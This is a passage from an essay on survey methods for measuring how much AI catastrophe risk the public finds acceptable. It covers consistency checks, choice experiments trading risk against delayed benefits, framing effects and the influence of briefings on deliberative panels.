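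A survey on AI risk could show respondents that they had asked for airline-grade safety and also accepted a 1% risk. Some might explain that the benefits justified the difference, and others might change an answer. This is a good way to separate considered views from slips, but it can't determine how much risk should be acceptable. Respondents can resolve the conflict by relaxing the safety standard or by lowering the risk they accept, and even consistent answers can rest on an arbitrary first number.

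### Choice experiments and deliberative panels

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between packages that differ in several ways, and researchers infer how much of one feature they would give up for another. One AI package might offer a cancer cure in 10 years with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and another the same cure in 20 years with a 0.5% risk. If people were evenly split, the typical respondent would consider ten more years of waiting about as bad as an extra half a percentage point of risk. Respondents never have to name a threshold. But the road-safety result suggests that when people choose between options, they give extra weight to the feature that seems most important, which here is probably safety.

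The results also depend on which outcomes the packages describe. *Demand for environmental policies to improve health*, a national choice experiment in the United States, found that leaving out information about illness made people appear to value avoiding early deaths more than they actually did. Similarly, if an AI survey mentioned only extinction, respondents might be reacting to smaller harms they assumed would come with it, such as lost jobs.

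Deliberative panels give a small group of ordinary citizens several days to hear from experts, question them and discuss the matter. They come closest to the long conversation that MacLean wanted for patients, and they leave time to explain what 1 in 10,000 means. But whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing has a lot of power. No published study seems to have tested whether panels with different briefings would settle on the same limit for AI risk. An organiser could test this by running several panels at once, half with a briefing approved by AI companies and half with one approved by their critics.
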